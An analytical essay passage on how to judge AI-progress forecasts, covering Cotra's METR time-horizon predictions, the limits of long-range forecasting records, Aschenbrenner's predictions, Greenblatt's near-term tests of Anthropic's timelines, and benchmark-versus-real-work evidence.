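On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The leading model then was Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours. In early March she wrote that this forecast already looked much too low, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours.

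In the meantime METR had published its very imprecise 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. In a March note on its methods, METR added that errors in the human completion times might have inflated the leading models' horizons. One correction would lower them by about 30%, although METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

A rough calculation shows how far a reading like this should move an estimate. On a scale of doublings, the estimate's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours suggests a standard error of about 0.9. Suppose that the earlier trend pointed to a horizon of 7 hours for Opus 4.6, with a standard error of half a doubling. The share of the gap that we should close is:

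0.5² / (0.5² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.24

Twelve hours is 0.78 doublings above 7 hours, so the estimate should rise by 0.18 doublings, to about 8 hours. If we were less sure of the trend, with a standard error of one doubling, the estimate should rise to about 9.4 hours. The starting figures are invented, but the estimate should stay well below 12 hours unless we think the trend is almost uninformative.

Cotra knew the reading was noisy and said she didn't take the exact number literally, but she had other reasons to revise upwards. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time. AI agents had also written an imperfect web browser and an imperfect C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

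She also had good reason to expect faster growth. Her January forecast implied a doubling time of almost six months. If we start from Opus 4.5's five hours in late November 2025 and assume a doubling every four months, we get nearly 50 hours by the end of 2026 without using the February reading. Doubling the January forecast was therefore easy to justify, but going from 50 hours to over 100 had to rest mostly on one imprecise estimate and some impressive examples.

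The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November doesn't show that Cotra was right in January and wrong in March, because it comes from METR's new, harder tasks and her March guess was about tasks like the old ones. If the same AI system could handle tasks three times as long on the old set, its horizon there would be 81 hours. We can't check this because the old tasks are unreliable at that length. Cotra had doubted that anyone would be able to measure the horizon she was forecasting.

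So we can't grade either forecast properly. A forecaster who uses a benchmark that AI has nearly mastered should say in advance what will count if somebody replaces it. When the latest measurement has such a wide range, she has more reason to widen her own range than to move her median fourfold.

### From one year to ten

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that even a forecaster with a long and fairly scored record may be good only at short-range questions. People get good at forecasting next year by making many forecasts and learning from the results, which nobody can do with questions that take twenty years to settle. Forecasters may also learn habits that work only over short periods, such as assuming that things will change more slowly than people expect.

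He gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. One forecaster says 2% every year and another says zero. There is an 82% chance that nothing will have happened after ten years, in which case the second forecaster will have the better record despite understanding the risk less well.

The Brier score hardly penalizes him even when he is finally wrong. If the catastrophe happens in the fiftieth year, his squared errors add up to 1.00 and hers to 0.98. A rule based on the logarithm of the probability would penalize him infinitely for saying zero, but only after the catastrophe.

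AI forecasters have recently done well by expecting the trend to continue or speed up. Someone who always expected this would have a good record until progress slowed. We can't tell from the record alone whether a forecaster understands why AI is improving or has just learned to predict fast progress.

Sempere mentions that Samotsvety's forecasters were relatively confident that AI would transform the world, while those the Forecasting Research Institute chose for its study of existential risk were more doubtful. Organisers of such groups look for people with good short-range records. If the groups disagree about AI in the long run, we can't use those records to decide which group is right.

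The direct evidence on long-range forecasting is thin. Sempere quotes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who wrote in 2015 that nobody had shown an ability to predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from obvious claims and lucky hits. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. A 2023 study was more encouraging, with experts getting a Brier score of 0.07 on slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead. But if the events happened only about 7.5% of the time, someone who knew only that rate would also have scored about 0.07.

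Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is a single-author example of the problem. This 165-page essay, which the former OpenAI researcher published in June 2024, predicted AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and a race between the United States and China. A retrospective in March 2026, for which Claude did most of the checking, found that his clearest miss was revenue. He had expected AI revenue to reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the best figure so far was $60 billion. A reader objected that being off by less than a factor of two, with months still to go, wasn't bad.

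Aschenbrenner deserves credit for making specific claims. A later scorecard rated AI abilities, the scale of training and capital spending as on track, but left open whether AGI would arrive by 2027. These successes count against the view that companies would soon stop investing. But they don't favor AGI in 2027 over AGI in 2035, because both would follow years of heavy spending and rising scores.

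The choice of claims also affected his grade. The retrospective at first had little on the race with China, which was central to the essay, and gained a section on it after a reader complained. The scorecard marked him wrong for predicting that openly available models would fall behind, since the best Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the leaders. Someone who graded only the spending claims would think much better of him. Sempere quotes the writer Dan Luu's finding that poor forecasters often pick out a few hits from their own records and use them to promote their next predictions. Luu found that the more accurate forecasters knew their subject in depth and tended to learn from their mistakes.

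### Questions that separate the two views

Forecasters can look for near-term questions on which the two sides disagree. In a late-2025 essay for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Ryan Greenblatt did this with Anthropic's official expectation of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic means AI that matches or beats Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on its own for weeks. Greenblatt put the chance of such AI by early 2027 at about 6%. He looked for earlier predictions that Anthropic would expect to come true and he wouldn't.

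Anthropic hadn't published enough near-term predictions, so Greenblatt built a schedule that would lead to powerful AI in March 2027 by compressing the AI 2027 scenario into 60% of the time. On this schedule, by September 2026 AI would make research engineers about five times as fast and would usually complete engineering tasks that take a person many months. Greenblatt expected only about a twofold speed-up by early 2027. METR's trend at the time pointed to a time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026.

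The results so far are mixed. Greenblatt suggested halving METR's horizons to estimate performance on a company's own engineering tasks. That reduces METR's 27 hours to 13.5, which is less than two working days and far short of many months. Unreleased models may do better, but they would need an enormous improvement to close that gap. But Anthropic's staff informally report that its internal models make them about 12 times as productive, well above the fivefold speed-up in the schedule.

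Self-reports are a poor measure of productivity, so the task lengths probably deserve more weight. But neither side expected this combination, because both assumed that large speed-ups and long independent tasks would arrive at roughly the same time. A survey of benchmark scores wouldn't have revealed that they might arrive at different times.

### Benchmarks and real work

Most near-term forecasts are about benchmarks because benchmarks give clear answers, but transformative AI depends on what AI can do outside them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give several reasons why AI's performance on benchmarks differs from its performance elsewhere. Researchers often design benchmarks to compare new AI systems with old ones instead of with people, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train their models to do well on the benchmarks.

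Hong and colleagues therefore gave AI systems work that Epoch AI's own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard expected of a person. In October 2026 the leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. This doesn't mean they could do 65% of the jobs, because a model that misses about a third of the requirements in every job may not complete any of them properly.

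Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test in November with six models. None met the employee standard on any task. The top two models on Epoch AI's benchmark index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly tied on the index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on the real work. A forecaster who had predicted both index scores exactly might still not have known which model would be more useful to Epoch AI.

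This is one small research organisation, and other employers may have work that suits AI better. The result is still a good example of evidence that helps separate the views. Someone like Erdil, who thinks benchmarks exaggerate how close AI is to replacing workers, would have expected it, but someone who thinks high benchmark scores mean AI can already do most office work would not.

The same gap can appear between a prediction's wording and what people take it to mean. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code by that September. Greenblatt thinks this didn't quite come true, and that it wouldn't have meant much even if it had. Anthropic's staff said around that time that Claude made them 20% to 40% faster, even though it probably wrote more than half of the code they kept.

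Revenue, however, is evidence against the view that AI is impressive only on tests. Customers pay for AI because they find it useful, and the AI Digest forecasters, who expected faster progress than almost anyone, underestimated revenue by nearly half. But $30 billion in revenue is about 0.03% of the world's yearly output, so AI is still far from transforming the economy.

### The case for relying on the record

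People who take near-term records seriously can reply that nothing better is available. We can't observe transformative AI before it arrives, and every other method relies on untested judgement. Despite his doubts, Sempere thinks forecasting does reasonably well compared with the alternatives. He warns that people who replace it with scenario planning may assume even more about the future and have less chance of noticing their mistakes.

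Repeated successes can also add up to strong evidence against sceptics who keep predicting a stall. Suppose a sceptic gives a 50% chance each year that AI progress will stall, and an optimist gives 10%. Each year without a stall favours the optimist by 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8 to 1. After five years the ratio is about 19 to 1. Something like this has happened with real forecasts. Most of the groups in Todd's comparison expected too little progress, and Cotra has had to revise her forecasts upwards more than once.

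But a second kind of sceptic expects steady progress for thirty years before AI can do most human work. If she also gave a 10% chance of a stall each year, the same five years do not change the odds between her and the optimist. People sometimes give critics of fast timelines too little credit because they confuse this second kind of sceptic with the first.

Near-term evidence is more useful against her when it concerns the process that is supposed to greatly speed up progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best recent example, because many short timelines assume that AI will speed up AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates what doubling the overall pace of progress would require. More computing power accounts for some of the progress, so algorithms would have to improve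 two to three times as fast as before. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, that work would have to go four to nine times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find, so she settles on a speed-up of about ten times.

If that is right, it is strong evidence against the view that AI would make little difference to research before the 2030s. But outsiders can't check how METR reached the estimate behind it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra's method also magnifies any error in that estimate. The squaring step alone turns METR's range for the overall acceleration, 1.3-fold to 3-fold, into a range of 1.7 to 9.

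The record also becomes more relevant as the forecast date gets closer. In 2020, skill at predicting the next year was little evidence for a forecast with a median of 2052. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which is about as far ahead as the questions in the AI Digest survey were. Respondents to that survey did well when a benchmark continued an existing trend, and badly when revenue grew much faster than it had before. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would require AI research to speed up well beyond anything on record, so it looks more like the revenue question.
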